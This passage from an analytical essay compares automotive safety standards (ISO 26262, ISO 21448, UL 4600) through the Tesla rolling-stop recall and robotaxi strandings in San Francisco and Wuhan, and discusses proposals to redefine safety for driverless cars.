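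A carmaker can hand such a budget to a supplier. Lower-level requirements inherit the ASIL of the goals they serve, so a company that makes only one chip can know how strict its work must be. ISO 26262 also has rules for the *development interface agreement*, in which the carmaker and supplier settle who is responsible for which safety work. ISO notes that IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for managing development across several organizations.

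Outsiders can also check the result. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes how an independent body certifies companies or products under IEC 61508 and related standards by checking whether they meet the requirements. An auditor can ask for the list of malfunctions, the rating of each, the methods the team used against systematic errors and the calculated hardware failure rate.

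An engineer can estimate a circuit's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. It is hard to estimate in the same way how often glare from a low sun will make a car fail to detect a pedestrian, because no part has to fail for this to happen. Suppose a team wanted to show through driving alone that it happens less than 10 times per billion hours. To be 95% confident, the team would need about 300 million hours without a single such failure, or 34 years with 1,000 cars driving day and night. Someone who wants each standard to have requirements that a developer can meet and an auditor can check therefore has good reason to cover glare and malfunctions in different standards.

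However, the failure-rate targets cover less than they seem to, because they apply to random hardware faults. The second edition of IEC 61508 (2010) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but lets a developer claim the target after meeting all the standard's requirements. For software, then, the auditor mainly checks that the developer followed a good process, not that a measured failure rate meets the target. Such a process is easier to audit than a broad argument about risk.

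The list of malfunctions may have gaps too. Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds to compile one for a vehicle that only drives slowly along a hard shoulder, and they warn that a team that relies on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios. They cite Johansson's suggestion that a list is probably complete once experts can find no scenario that leads to a new safety goal. This test makes the task more manageable because thousands of scenarios may lead to the same goal. Schildbach is more pessimistic about fully automated cars, for which the number of requirements "explodes" and may even become infinite, but thinks a restricted operational design domain would help.

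### ISO 21448 and the other layers

The limit would be hard to defend if nobody had to deal with the hazards beyond it. The main standard for this purpose is ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published in June 2022 to replace a preliminary version from 2019. Its subject is the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, and it covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies. These are of two kinds:

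- An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, it may not say what the car should do at an uncommon road sign.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as the limited range of a sensor.

An insufficiency has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes, which can happen without any part malfunctioning. The performance insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake. The braking creates a hazard, which can lead to harm if, say, another car is following closely.

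Harm sometimes requires two insufficiencies at once. Suppose a car steers itself on the motorway while a driver supervises, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. If the steering system misreads the road, an attentive driver can correct it, but the error goes uncorrected if the driver has dozed off and the camera doesn't detect that the driver is asleep. ISO treats the driver's inattention as foreseeable misuse, so the developer has to consider it rather than simply blame the driver.

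ISO based its newer definition of a hazard on the one in ISO 26262, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". The new definition, a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, is somewhat circular, but it no longer requires any departure from the design intent.

ISO 21448 also uses different methods. The developer sets an *acceptance criterion*, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre based on traffic statistics, and then a *validation target* to show that the car meets it, such as an endurance run of a certain length without hazardous behaviour. The standard has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and another on monitoring cars in use. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but keeps them apart because they need different measures; more careful coding, for example, would not help a camera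 that faces the sun.

ISO/PAS 8800 now covers AI components, and developers use it together with the other two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a case study of an AI model that estimates a car battery's charge. It uses ISO/PAS 8800 to assess the model, including its training data, and ISO 26262 to assess the conventional monitor that can override the model.

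A table in ISO 21448 also assigns other causes of harm to other standards, such as attacks on a vehicle's security to ISO/SAE 21434 and eye damage from a lidar beam to IEC 60825. Some causes appear under several standards. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both cover foreseeable misuse and the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, so the standards are less cleanly separated than the idea of layers suggests. An overlap is safer than a gap, as long as neither team leaves the problem to the other.

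UL 4600 can be one of the layers. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several employees of the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, correctly working but inadequate functions to ISO 21448, and the overarching safety case to UL 4600. On this view, a narrow definition of "hazard" in ISO 26262 does no harm, because nobody relies on ISO 26262 alone.

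### What counts as unintended behaviour

How narrow the definition is depends on how engineers read the phrase "unintended behaviour with respect to its design intent". If a camera works as specified but misses a pedestrian because of the sun, one engineer might say the car did what its design allows, while another might call the behaviour unintended because nobody meant the car to miss pedestrians.

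Stolte and colleagues find ISO 26262's definitions of hazard and malfunctioning behaviour applicable to automated driving because they take malfunctioning behaviour to include unintended behaviour as well as failures. Their summary omits the phrase "with respect to its design intent", which makes the definition of malfunctioning behaviour easier to read broadly. One of their safety goals requires the vehicle to detect relevant obstacles and stop for them. A vehicle with no sensor fault could still violate this goal if its sensors did not detect obstacles well enough.

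According to Schildbach, faults in hardware or software matter to functional safety only if they make the system deviate from its intended behaviour, so functional safety "is not concerned with the safety of the intended behavior". Schildbach does not see this as a reason to abandon ISO 26262, and points to the standard that later became ISO 21448 as a complement.

The two papers do not respond to each other, and they conflict less than these statements suggest, because a definition can apply to automated driving without covering all its dangers. But they suggest different answers about the camera. Missing the pedestrian is a malfunction if "intent" means what the developer was trying to achieve, but not if it means the specification.

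Van Eikema Hommes had already criticized the narrow reading in a 2016 report, because a team that follows it may overlook unsafe interactions between systems that are each performing their intended function. The report compares ISO 26262 with the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. ISO 26262 does include interactions between electronic systems, but only as a source of malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 has since covered some of what ISO 26262 leaves out. One of its examples is a parking brake that comes on while the automated driving function is active.

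### The rolling stop

In early 2022 Tesla recalled cars because it had programmed their driving system to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. This is a better test of the definition than the camera example, because Tesla chose the behaviour deliberately and it did not depend on what a sensor could detect.

The software did what its designers intended, so on Schildbach's reading there was no malfunctioning behaviour and therefore no hazard in ISO 26262's sense. If a coding error had let the same car roll through at 7 mph, that would have been a malfunction. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb would be in danger either way, and probably not much more at 7 mph than at 5.6.

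The broad reading is hard to apply to the rolling stop because the designers chose that behaviour. Calling it unintended on the grounds that the real intent was to drive safely and lawfully replaces what the designers intended with what they should have intended. By that reasoning, any dangerous behaviour would be a malfunction, and the term would no longer distinguish the subject of ISO 26262 from that of ISO 21448.

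Under ISO 26262, a specification is at fault only if it departs from what the company intended. The standard does count mistakes in a specification as systematic faults, and IEC's guide lists incorrect specifications among the causes of dangerous failures. But ISO explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that cause a deviation from it. If the company wanted a maximum speed of 5.6 mph, a specification that gave 56 mph because somebody lost a decimal point would be such a fault, but one that gave 5.6 mph would not. This supports Schildbach's reading, which also fits the wording of the definition better.

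Using ISO 26262 on its own is awkward because the developer's description of the function determines what counts as a malfunction. A rolling stop is a malfunction if the description requires a full stop at every stop sign, but not if it permits rolling at up to 5.6 mph. US vehicle safety law covers more than malfunctions. Van Eikema Hommes summarizes it as protecting the public from unreasonable risk of accidents due to a vehicle's design, construction, or performance.

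Defenders of the layered approach can reply that ISO 21448 exists for this kind of case. The rule for stop signs is part of what ISO 21448 calls the *driving policy*, the strategy and rules that define which actions are acceptable. A rule that contributes to hazardous behaviour is an insufficiency of specification, even if it is complete and the software follows it perfectly. Suppose the rule lets the car roll only when it detects nobody nearby. A child who comes out from behind a parked van could be the triggering condition. The developer would have to identify this possibility, estimate the risk and, if the risk is unreasonable, change the rule.

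This reply is right about scope. ISO 21448 also covers driver assistance, which UL 4600 does not. The recalled cars needed a driver's supervision, so UL 4600 would not have applied to them.

Even when a standard covers a hazard, the developer may reach the wrong answer. A developer might estimate that rolling through an empty junction at jogging pace adds almost no risk, and conclude that the rule meets its acceptance criterion. The manoeuvre is illegal, but that would not settle the question, because the criterion concerns risk. The same could happen under UL 4600. At the time of the recall, developers had only the preliminary version of ISO 21448, and the full version came out a few months later.

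### Four examples under four standards

The table applies the standards to a broken sensor, a sensor blinded by the sun, a rolling stop and a maintenance error, such as a mechanic misaligning a sensor. The standards don't mention most of these cases, so the entries are interpretations. The maintenance error is the least obvious entry. IEC's guide lists human error as a cause of dangerous failures, and ISO 26262 covers the service phase of a car's life. ISO 21448 covers how a sensor's mounting affects its output, but leaves faults to ISO 26262.

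| Example | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | Hardware failure, in scope if a safety function relies on the sensor | Fault that can cause malfunctioning behaviour | Out of scope, because ISO 26262 covers it | In scope |
| Sensor blinded by sun | Environmental influence, in scope if it can stop a safety function from working | No malfunction if the sensor meets its specification | Performance insufficiency, with the sun as the triggering condition | In scope |
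| Rolling stop | Potential source of harm, but in scope only if it affects a safety function | No malfunction, because the design intent permits it | Insufficiency of specification if it contributes to hazardous behaviour | In scope if the car drives without human supervision |
| Maintenance error | Human error that can cause a dangerous failure | In scope if it leads to malfunctioning behaviour | Mostly a matter for ISO 26262 | In scope |

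## The case for covering every source of harm in one safety case

Defenders of the layered approach are satisfied if every hazard belongs to some standard. Supporters of UL 4600 think this stops being enough once the driver is gone. Their argument, which draws largely on Koopman and Widen, has four steps:

1. The designers of an ordinary car do not have to foresee everything, because the driver handles what they missed.
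2. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so the work passes to the machine and the company that runs it.
3. The separate standards each cover part of this work, and some of it falls between them.
4. Somebody therefore has to argue that the car and everything it relies on are safe together, whatever the source of harm.

### What the driver used to do

Koopman and Widen list four duties that the industry has traditionally left to the driver: coping with things nobody planned for, keeping the vehicle within its limits, fitting in with other road users, and respecting the law and ethical norms. A driver who meets a flooded road may perform all four within a minute. She notices the water, decides that her car can't cross it, lets a van reverse past her and finds a legal place to turn round. No engineer wrote a requirement for any of this, but somebody has to write them for a driverless car.

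The controllability score in ISO 26262 also assumes a driver, so, as Shinde and colleagues point out, it cannot apply directly to cars that never need a human to take over. The simplest fix is to assume that nobody can avoid the harm and always give controllability the maximum score of 3. The table shows how this affects three hypothetical faults, with scores in the order exposure, severity, controllability.

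| Fault | With a driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Steering pulls slightly to one side on the motorway | 4, 3, 0: quality management only | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10: ASIL D |
| Brakes respond slightly late in town | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7: ASIL A | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9: ASIL C |
| Steering locks at motorway speed | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10: ASIL D | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10: ASIL D |

The slight pull needed no special treatment when a driver would have corrected it almost without noticing. It now gets the strictest level. This fix is cautious, but engineers can no longer use the score to tell hazards apart, because it is always 3.

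Shinde and colleagues propose two measures to fill the gap. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state in time. *Predictability* is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They grade transferability from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no usable backup, and compare the grade claimed for the design with the grade that tests support. For example, a truck whose backup can pull onto the hard shoulder might have a design grade of T1. On a bridge without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which might lower the grade to T2. The developer then has to qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such bridges.

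If this repair works, the lack of a driver is not by itself a reason to abandon ISO 26262. But the rating still begins with a malfunction, so a hazard that arises without one is never listed, however well controllability is scored.

### Gaps between the standards

Koopman and Widen find no explicit requirement in ISO 26262 to examine how unrelated hazards combine, or to estimate the risk of the whole system. ISO 21448 covers many hazards that involve no fault, but they think it relies on developers being able to make their specifications complete enough before release. It also mainly addresses crashes that result from the car's own sensing, behaviour or specification. Both standards allow a team to ask whether the company employs enough remote staff for an unusually difficult night, but neither clearly requires it.

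One answer is to read the existing definitions more broadly, as Stolte and colleagues did with "malfunctioning behaviour". Koopman and Widen reject this because a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the reading that costs least to meet. They think a standard's intended meaning should be written explicitly in its text.

However, they accept that ISO 26262 might keep narrower terms, provided that a team using wider ones can still conform. This brings them fairly close to the defenders of layers, since both sides can accept a separate standard for faults. The remaining question is whether the layers together make a vehicle safe if no document requires the developer to consider them together.

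### Thousands of rare hazards

Rare hazards can add up to a large risk, as the earlier example of 2,000 kinds of hazard showed. The most obvious way to make a car safer, driving it and fixing whatever goes wrong, also doesn't work against them. The table compares two hypothetical cars that start out equally dangerous.

| | A few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
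| Frequency of each | One event per million km | One event per billion km |
| Total | One event per 100,000 km | One event per 100,000 km |
| What 10 million km of testing finds | All 10, about ten times each | About 100, nearly all of them once |
| Total after fixing everything found | Close to zero | One event per 101,000 km |

The engineers of the second car have fixed 100 hazards and removed 1% of the risk. To halve the risk, they would have to drive about 690 million km to encounter 5,000 hazards, and fix them all. Koopman (2018) made a similar comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented to a NASA workshop. If there were 100,000 rare "surprises", a billion miles of testing would reveal 1% of them, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

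If the second car is the realistic one, a developer cannot finish the list of hazards before release. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that the car must be able to detect surprises and stay safe anyway. UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators so that the company keeps looking for hazards after release. This also favours a wide scope, because an unlisted hazard could be a fault, a sensor limit or a human act.

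Nobody knows how heavy the tail is. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one hazard. A car that learns to slow down whenever it is unsure might remove hundreds at once, and the 2018 post recommends generalizing from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations. A fix may also remove none. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, train its cars to stop for school buses.

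Recent experience fits the argument but does not prove it. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. A growing fleet would have more such encounters even if the rate per kilometre stayed the same. Some of these situations are ordinary. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic. Koopman would still call these edge cases if the training data contained too few of them, even if human drivers see them often.

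Companies have dealt with rare situations by letting the car ask a person for help. Koopman considers this reasonable, but says the car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant must understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds or more, and must have the time and the means to resolve the situation. The company must also keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because a car that asks whether a light is red cannot check the answer.

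The safety of a robotaxi that relies on remote help is limited by the phone link, the staff and the number of requests that arrive at once, none of which is part of the car.

### North Beach, August 2023

On the night of 11 August 2023, about ten robotaxis belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, stalled on two narrow streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. Fortune (2023) reported that other Cruise cars stalled several miles away, near a music festival in Golden Gate Park. A police officer drove one stalled car away but could not take control of the others. A day earlier, California had approved a large expansion of robotaxi services in the city.

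Cruise first blamed the festival, whose crowds had overloaded the phone network. Police confirmed the connectivity problem, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) describes a different account that Cruise gave five days after the incident. In that account, a pedestrian deliberately obstructed one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. Limited bandwidth also delayed the advisers' guidance to several cars. The cars resumed their routes after about 15 minutes.

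The phone network therefore did not start the jam, though it probably prolonged it. The correction makes the incident a better example for UL 4600's supporters, because the jam had several causes and no car had a known fault. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's governing board, told KTVU that however the cars got stuck, the remote staff could not reach them in time to move them.

UL 4600 brings all of this into one safety case. The pedestrian counts as a malicious act by someone outside the car. If Cruise argued that a stopped car was safe because an adviser would soon move it, then the advisers and the network that connected them to the car were part of the item. An assessor could have asked for claims like these, whose figures are invented:

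| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened that night |
|---|---|---|
| A car that meets a blocked street goes round it. | Simulations with one stopped robotaxi | Other Cruise cars queued behind the first. |
| An adviser responds within 30 seconds, even during a festival. | Measurements of the phone link at earlier large events | Limited bandwidth delayed the advisers. |
| If no adviser responds, the car leaves the traffic lane by itself. | Tests with the link switched off | Cars stood in the street for about 15 minutes. |

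The last claim is close to what Cruise told KTVU, that its cars would try to pull off the road if the network failed and could drive without remote support. A slow network may be a harder case than a failed one, because the car has to decide how long to wait.

The narrower standards might cover only part of this hazard. Koopman and Widen read ISO 26262's "item" as including an autonomous vehicle's support infrastructure, though they note other possible readings. Even on their reading, ISO 26262 would cover the hazard only if a malfunction caused it, and a crowded phone network is not obviously malfunctioning. Under ISO 21448, the car's inability to get past a teasing pedestrian could be a functional insufficiency. The queue, the bandwidth and the number of advisers fit less easily, because that standard defines a hazard by the vehicle's behaviour.

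UL 4600 would have required Cruise to deal with these questions, but not to answer them well. Cruise could have argued that a 15-minute jam is an acceptable risk.

### Strandings in 2025 and 2026

A larger stranding followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars blocked streets, with some cars stopped in the middle of junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, according to Fortune (2025).

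Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. But the cars occasionally requested human confirmation of a decision, a precaution from the company's early days, and the blackout led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out phone networks.

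A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can immobilise a fleet. Suppose that 1,000 cars share 30 advisers, that each request takes one minute, and that a car normally asks for help once per hour of driving. The advisers can handle 1,800 requests an hour but receive fewer than 1,000, so at any moment fewer than 20 cars are waiting.

In a blackout, each car sends a request after every six minutes of driving. The advisers still handle only 1,800 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about once every 33 minutes. It drives for 6 of those minutes and waits for the other 27, so at any moment about 820 of the 1,000 cars are standing at a junction. A developer who tested one car at one dark junction would have seen a one-minute delay.

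Koopman told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if a company treats each car as independent. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they need to request help less often. This may solve the problem for blackouts. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

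On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). DigiconAsia cites local reports that the cars had lost their connection. If something in Baidu's system did break, the Wuhan outage is weaker evidence for a broad concept of hazard than the San Francisco cases, because a standard about malfunctions could cover it as long as the item included the company's servers.

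On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck again in San Francisco, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* lists no injuries. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of charge and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. An empty battery is not a defect, and the date of the fireworks was predictable. A safety case that relies on cars returning to a depot to charge would have to consider evenings when they can't get there.

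### Objections and replies

UL 4600 lets the developer choose what "safe" means. Koopman and Widen, who want the standard to evolve rather than disappear, acknowledge this. A company could set a 30-minute limit for blocking a street, and the North Beach jam would then have been within it. Supporters can reply that the company at least has to write the figure down and defend it, and that ISO 26262's "unreasonable risk" also leaves the threshold to judgement. This only partly answers the objection, because an assessor can reject a poor argument for 30 minutes, but the standard contains no figure to replace it.

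Long lists of prompts may also invite box-ticking. Koopman and Widen's point about companies that seek the least demanding reading of a standard applies to UL 4600 as much as to ISO 26262. A team in a hurry could answer a prompt about communications by noting that its phone provider covers 99% of the city, without considering service during a festival. UL 4600 tries to prevent this by stating that its lists are incomplete and, since 2022, by requiring the assessor to examine the technical substance. A good assessor would ask about the festival, but a weak one might be reassured by the long list, even though the heavy-tail argument implies that no list can be complete.

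Conformance is also voluntary, and a company may keep its safety argument secret. Four weeks after the Wuhan stranding, Baidu had not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Conforming to UL 4600 would not have obliged Baidu to publish what it had argued beforehand about a lost connection. UL 4600 therefore cannot provide public accountability by itself. Supporters would concede this if they replied, correctly, that a private standards body has no power to compel anyone and that governments should do so.

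Some developers prefer a method of their own. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo (2020) describes UL 4600 as a "suggested standard" and finds no single published approach fully sufficient. Its own method has three layers:

- hardware, including backup brakes and steering
- driving behaviour, which Waymo judges by whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and follows the rules of the road
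- operations, including remote assistance, plans for incidents and work with emergency services.

Before each new deployment, Waymo reviews the results from all three layers and applies its engineering judgement. A board of its executives resolves safety issues.

This is a weaker objection to a wide scope than it seems, because Waymo's method also extends well beyond faults and beyond the car. UL 4600 does not prescribe a method, so Waymo's results could serve as evidence in a safety case. UL 4600 would add a written argument connecting those results to a claim, and an independent assessor, although that assessor may be an employee too.

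The December 2025 blackout showed that a company can plan for operations and still underestimate a surge in requests, but not whether UL 4600 would have prevented this. Finding out would require comparing companies that conform to the standard with companies that do not, which is difficult because assessments are secret.

### Use in industry and law

The same secrecy makes uptake hard to measure, since a company can conform without outsiders knowing. Engineers at Torc use UL 4600 for the overarching safety case in their published work, but this does not establish that Torc's trucks conform. Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, agrees that a truck must be safe when everything works as intended, and names ISO 21448 as the most relevant standard for this kind of safety. It also criticizes traditional safety analyses that a company performs once and then leaves alone.

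The safety case has spread further than UL 4600. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, the company's procedures for managing safety from development to use on the road. During the drafting, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report.

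Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows how closely the draft's approach resembles UL 4600's. The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain, identify hazards, and argue from evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also investigate safety-relevant events on the road, report them to the authorities, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The draft set no numerical performance limits and mandated no particular technology.

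The UN rules require a safety case but not conformance with UL 4600, and they answer some of the objections to the standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, so manufacturers cannot choose their target entirely freely. Audits and reports to the authorities are compulsory in countries that adopt the rules. "Competent" still needs interpretation, and its meaning is unclear for a fleet, since no human driver has had to wait in a queue of 820 cars for permission to cross a junction.

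The United States supported the UN rules, but they do not change US law automatically. Each country that signed the underlying 1998 agreement decides whether and how to adopt them, and according to Sidley, the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which suits a braking test better than a safety case. In the United States, manufacturers also certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities approve vehicles before sale.

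The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the UN draft and said the US position on the draft could relate to future domestic action. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the mix of state rules with a federal framework. When Sidley published its analysis in March, the United States still had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems.

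## The case that UL 4600's own idea of safety is too narrow

Koopman led the technical work on UL 4600, but four years after its publication he and Widen, a legal scholar, argued that its definition of "safe" is too narrow. Under UL 4600, an item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case has to show this for a given application in a given environment. Koopman and Widen object to the first part because some things that people reasonably expect of a safe car are hard to express as the probability and severity of a loss, and to the second because nobody can fully describe the environment of a public road in advance.

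### Four gaps

The gaps that Koopman and Widen find in current definitions correspond to the four duties that used to fall to the driver.

Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety engineering to cover the whole life of a driverless car, including fixing gaps in its requirements, because these cars operate in an *open world* that keeps changing after release.

The cars must also *enforce their own operating limits*, which is hard because a machine-learning system may not detect what its training left out. If few people in the training images wore yellow, the car may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as plastic that is harmless to hit.

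Koopman and Widen call traffic an *ad hoc system of systems*, in which fire crews, roadworks, buses and other robotaxis interact although nobody designed them as a whole. A car can avoid every collision and still cause trouble for the others. A human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead might take another street, while a robotaxi that does not recognise the situation drives on and gets in the crews' way. A design team cannot analyse every such interaction, so Koopman and Widen suggest rules of behaviour instead. For example, the car should leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, however low the software estimates the collision risk to be. It should also avoid streets where another robotaxi is already stuck, a rule that might have shortened the queue in North Beach.

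Finally, there are *legal and ethical constraints*. Suppose a study found that rolling through stop signs prevents so many rear-end collisions that it makes traffic safer overall. Koopman and Widen think people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the car would be breaking traffic law automatically.

UL 4600 already covers much of what is needed for the open world and operating limits. It requires developers to address unforecast snow in their safety argument and to keep measuring after release. Koopman and Widen credit it for this, and on these two points they mostly object that its definitions are narrower than its requirements. UL 4600 falls further short on legal and ethical constraints, which it leaves out of scope.

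### The proposed definitions

The table paraphrases four of the new definitions.

| Term | Proposed meaning | What it adds to UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself, negative effects on society, damage to property or the environment, and injury or death of animals or people | The outcome no longer has to be "substantive", and disruption to others can count by itself. |
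| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how important the consequences are to stakeholders | Many small losses can matter more than their sum, for instance if they keep affecting the same group of people. |
| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system | A rule can apply even where breaking it would reduce the total risk. |
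| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints | The case has to cover more than total risk, and the words "in a given environment" disappear. |

The argument in a safety case would also have to be "sound" rather than "valid". In logic, a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true.

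"Acceptable" would then mean that the safety case shows the system meeting all its constraints. These would normally include a limit on total risk, and could include being safer than a human driver. The main practical change is that a developer could no longer make up for failing one constraint by doing very well on the others. When risks are summed, fewer crashes in glare can offset more crashes in snow.

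Koopman repeated these definitions unchanged in two talks the following year. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, February 2025) gives more examples of constraints, such as not driving negligently and obeying local rules about where passengers may get out. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, June 2025) criticizes the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, by comparing it to calling food "non-toxic." People want food that is edible, which is a much higher standard. UL 4600's latest edition came out a year before the paper, so the standard has not adopted the proposal.

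### A cautious stop in front of a fire engine

The best test of what the new definitions would change is the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of robotaxis obstructing its crews. None has been definitively linked to an injury. In some such incidents, the car blocks the way because it has stopped to reduce the risk of a crash.

A cautious stop that obstructs emergency crews is probably a hazard under UL 4600's present wording, because the delay can lead to injury or property damage, but the developer can still argue that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a fleet obstructs emergency crews 100 times a year, and the developer estimates that 1 in 2,000 of these delays causes a death. That is one death every 20 years, which might seem small compared with the crashes that cautious stops prevent. The argument depends almost entirely on the 1 in 2,000 estimate, which is very hard to measure.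 Even if investigators had established that none of the 74 San Francisco incidents hurt anyone, the true rate of injury could still be as high as about 4% (at 95% confidence).

Under the proposed wording, the developer could recognise a problem without this estimate. Obstructing a crew is a negative effect on society, so each of the 100 incidents is a loss even if no one gets hurt, and together they form a pattern. If the fire department requires cars to leave the lane for a fire engine, a car that stops in the lane breaks a safety constraint. Koopman asks in his February talk how a design team is supposed to assign a consequence to blocking a fire truck, and answers that rules and regulations help.

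The stop therefore counts under both wordings, but UL 4600 gives the developer more room to accept it. A good assessor could reject the estimate of 1 in 2,000. A conscientious developer could write the fire department's rule into its safety case today, because UL 4600 lets developers decide what "safe" means. The new definitions would matter most for companies that do only what the standard requires.

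### The regulator's letter of July 2026

US regulators have since treated obstruction as a safety problem in its own right. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus their resources on fixing this immediately. It also called them to meetings by the end of the month and said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

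The letter did not name any companies or incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Local media had reported in late May that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

NHTSA's reasoning resembles Koopman and Widen's. In its letter, the agency objects to a pattern of obstruction without citing injuries or weighing the obstruction against the crashes that driverless cars avoid. It also notes that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

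But NHTSA made this point without new definitions, calling the failure a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The term clearly fits a car that does not recognise a flare. If a car recognises the scene and stops in the lane as designed, the term fits only if the design itself counts as an insufficiency of specification. NHTSA also denied in the letter that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", so developers can hardly excuse these failures as part of the heavy tail of unusual hazards.

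### The case for counting crashes

Many people think safety should be judged by the total number of people hurt. On this view, a fleet that prevents hundreds of crashes for each fire engine it delays makes the roads safer, and a rule that keeps it off the road leads to more deaths. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the association's head complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

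Crashes are also easier to count than most other kinds of harm, though comparing the counts takes work. Two weeks after NHTSA's letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this as follows:

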